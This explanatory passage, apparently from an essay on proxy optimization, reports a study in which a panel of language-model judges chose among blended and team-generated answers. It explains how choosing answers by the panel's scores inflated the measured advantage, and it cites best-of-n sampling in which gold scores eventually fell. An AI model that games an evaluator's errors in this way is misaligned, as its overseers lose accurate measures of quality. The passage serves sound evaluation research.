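The low win rate for blending may partly reflect the model that did it, since Claude Sonnet wrote the blended answers and Claude Opus wrote the baseline. Maryanskyy and colleagues also tried only one round of blending, and repeated revision might work better. The apparent advantage of including a weaker model needs a further test, because they had not planned that comparison in advance and the swap changed the mix of model families as well as the models' strength.

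### The selector as another proxy

The selection panel's scores were proxies for answer quality, and selecting on them inflated the mixed strong team's measured advantage. Its lead over a tie fell from 31 percentage points with the original judges to 11 with independent ones. Regressional failure predicts this drop, because a panel that picks an answer partly through its own errors is likely to repeat those errors when it grades the answer. The panel members also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Averaged over tasks, the selected answers won 96 per cent of comparisons according to Claude Sonnet but only 60 per cent according to DeepSeek.

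The independent figures are more trustworthy, but they also come from language models, which may share a bias towards certain styles. No people rated the answers. A third independent judge scored 99.6 per cent of its comparisons as ties, so the researchers left it out of their main estimate.

Picking one of three answers exploits a judge's errors only slightly. A system that generates thousands of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one is doing best-of-n sampling, and gold scores in the 2022 study eventually fell with this method. A more varied pool contains better answers, but it may also contain more kinds of answer that the judge overrates. Variety helps only if the judge scores the better answers higher than the overrated ones, and a designer can tell whether it does only by using an evaluator that took no part in the selection and doesn't share the judge's errors.
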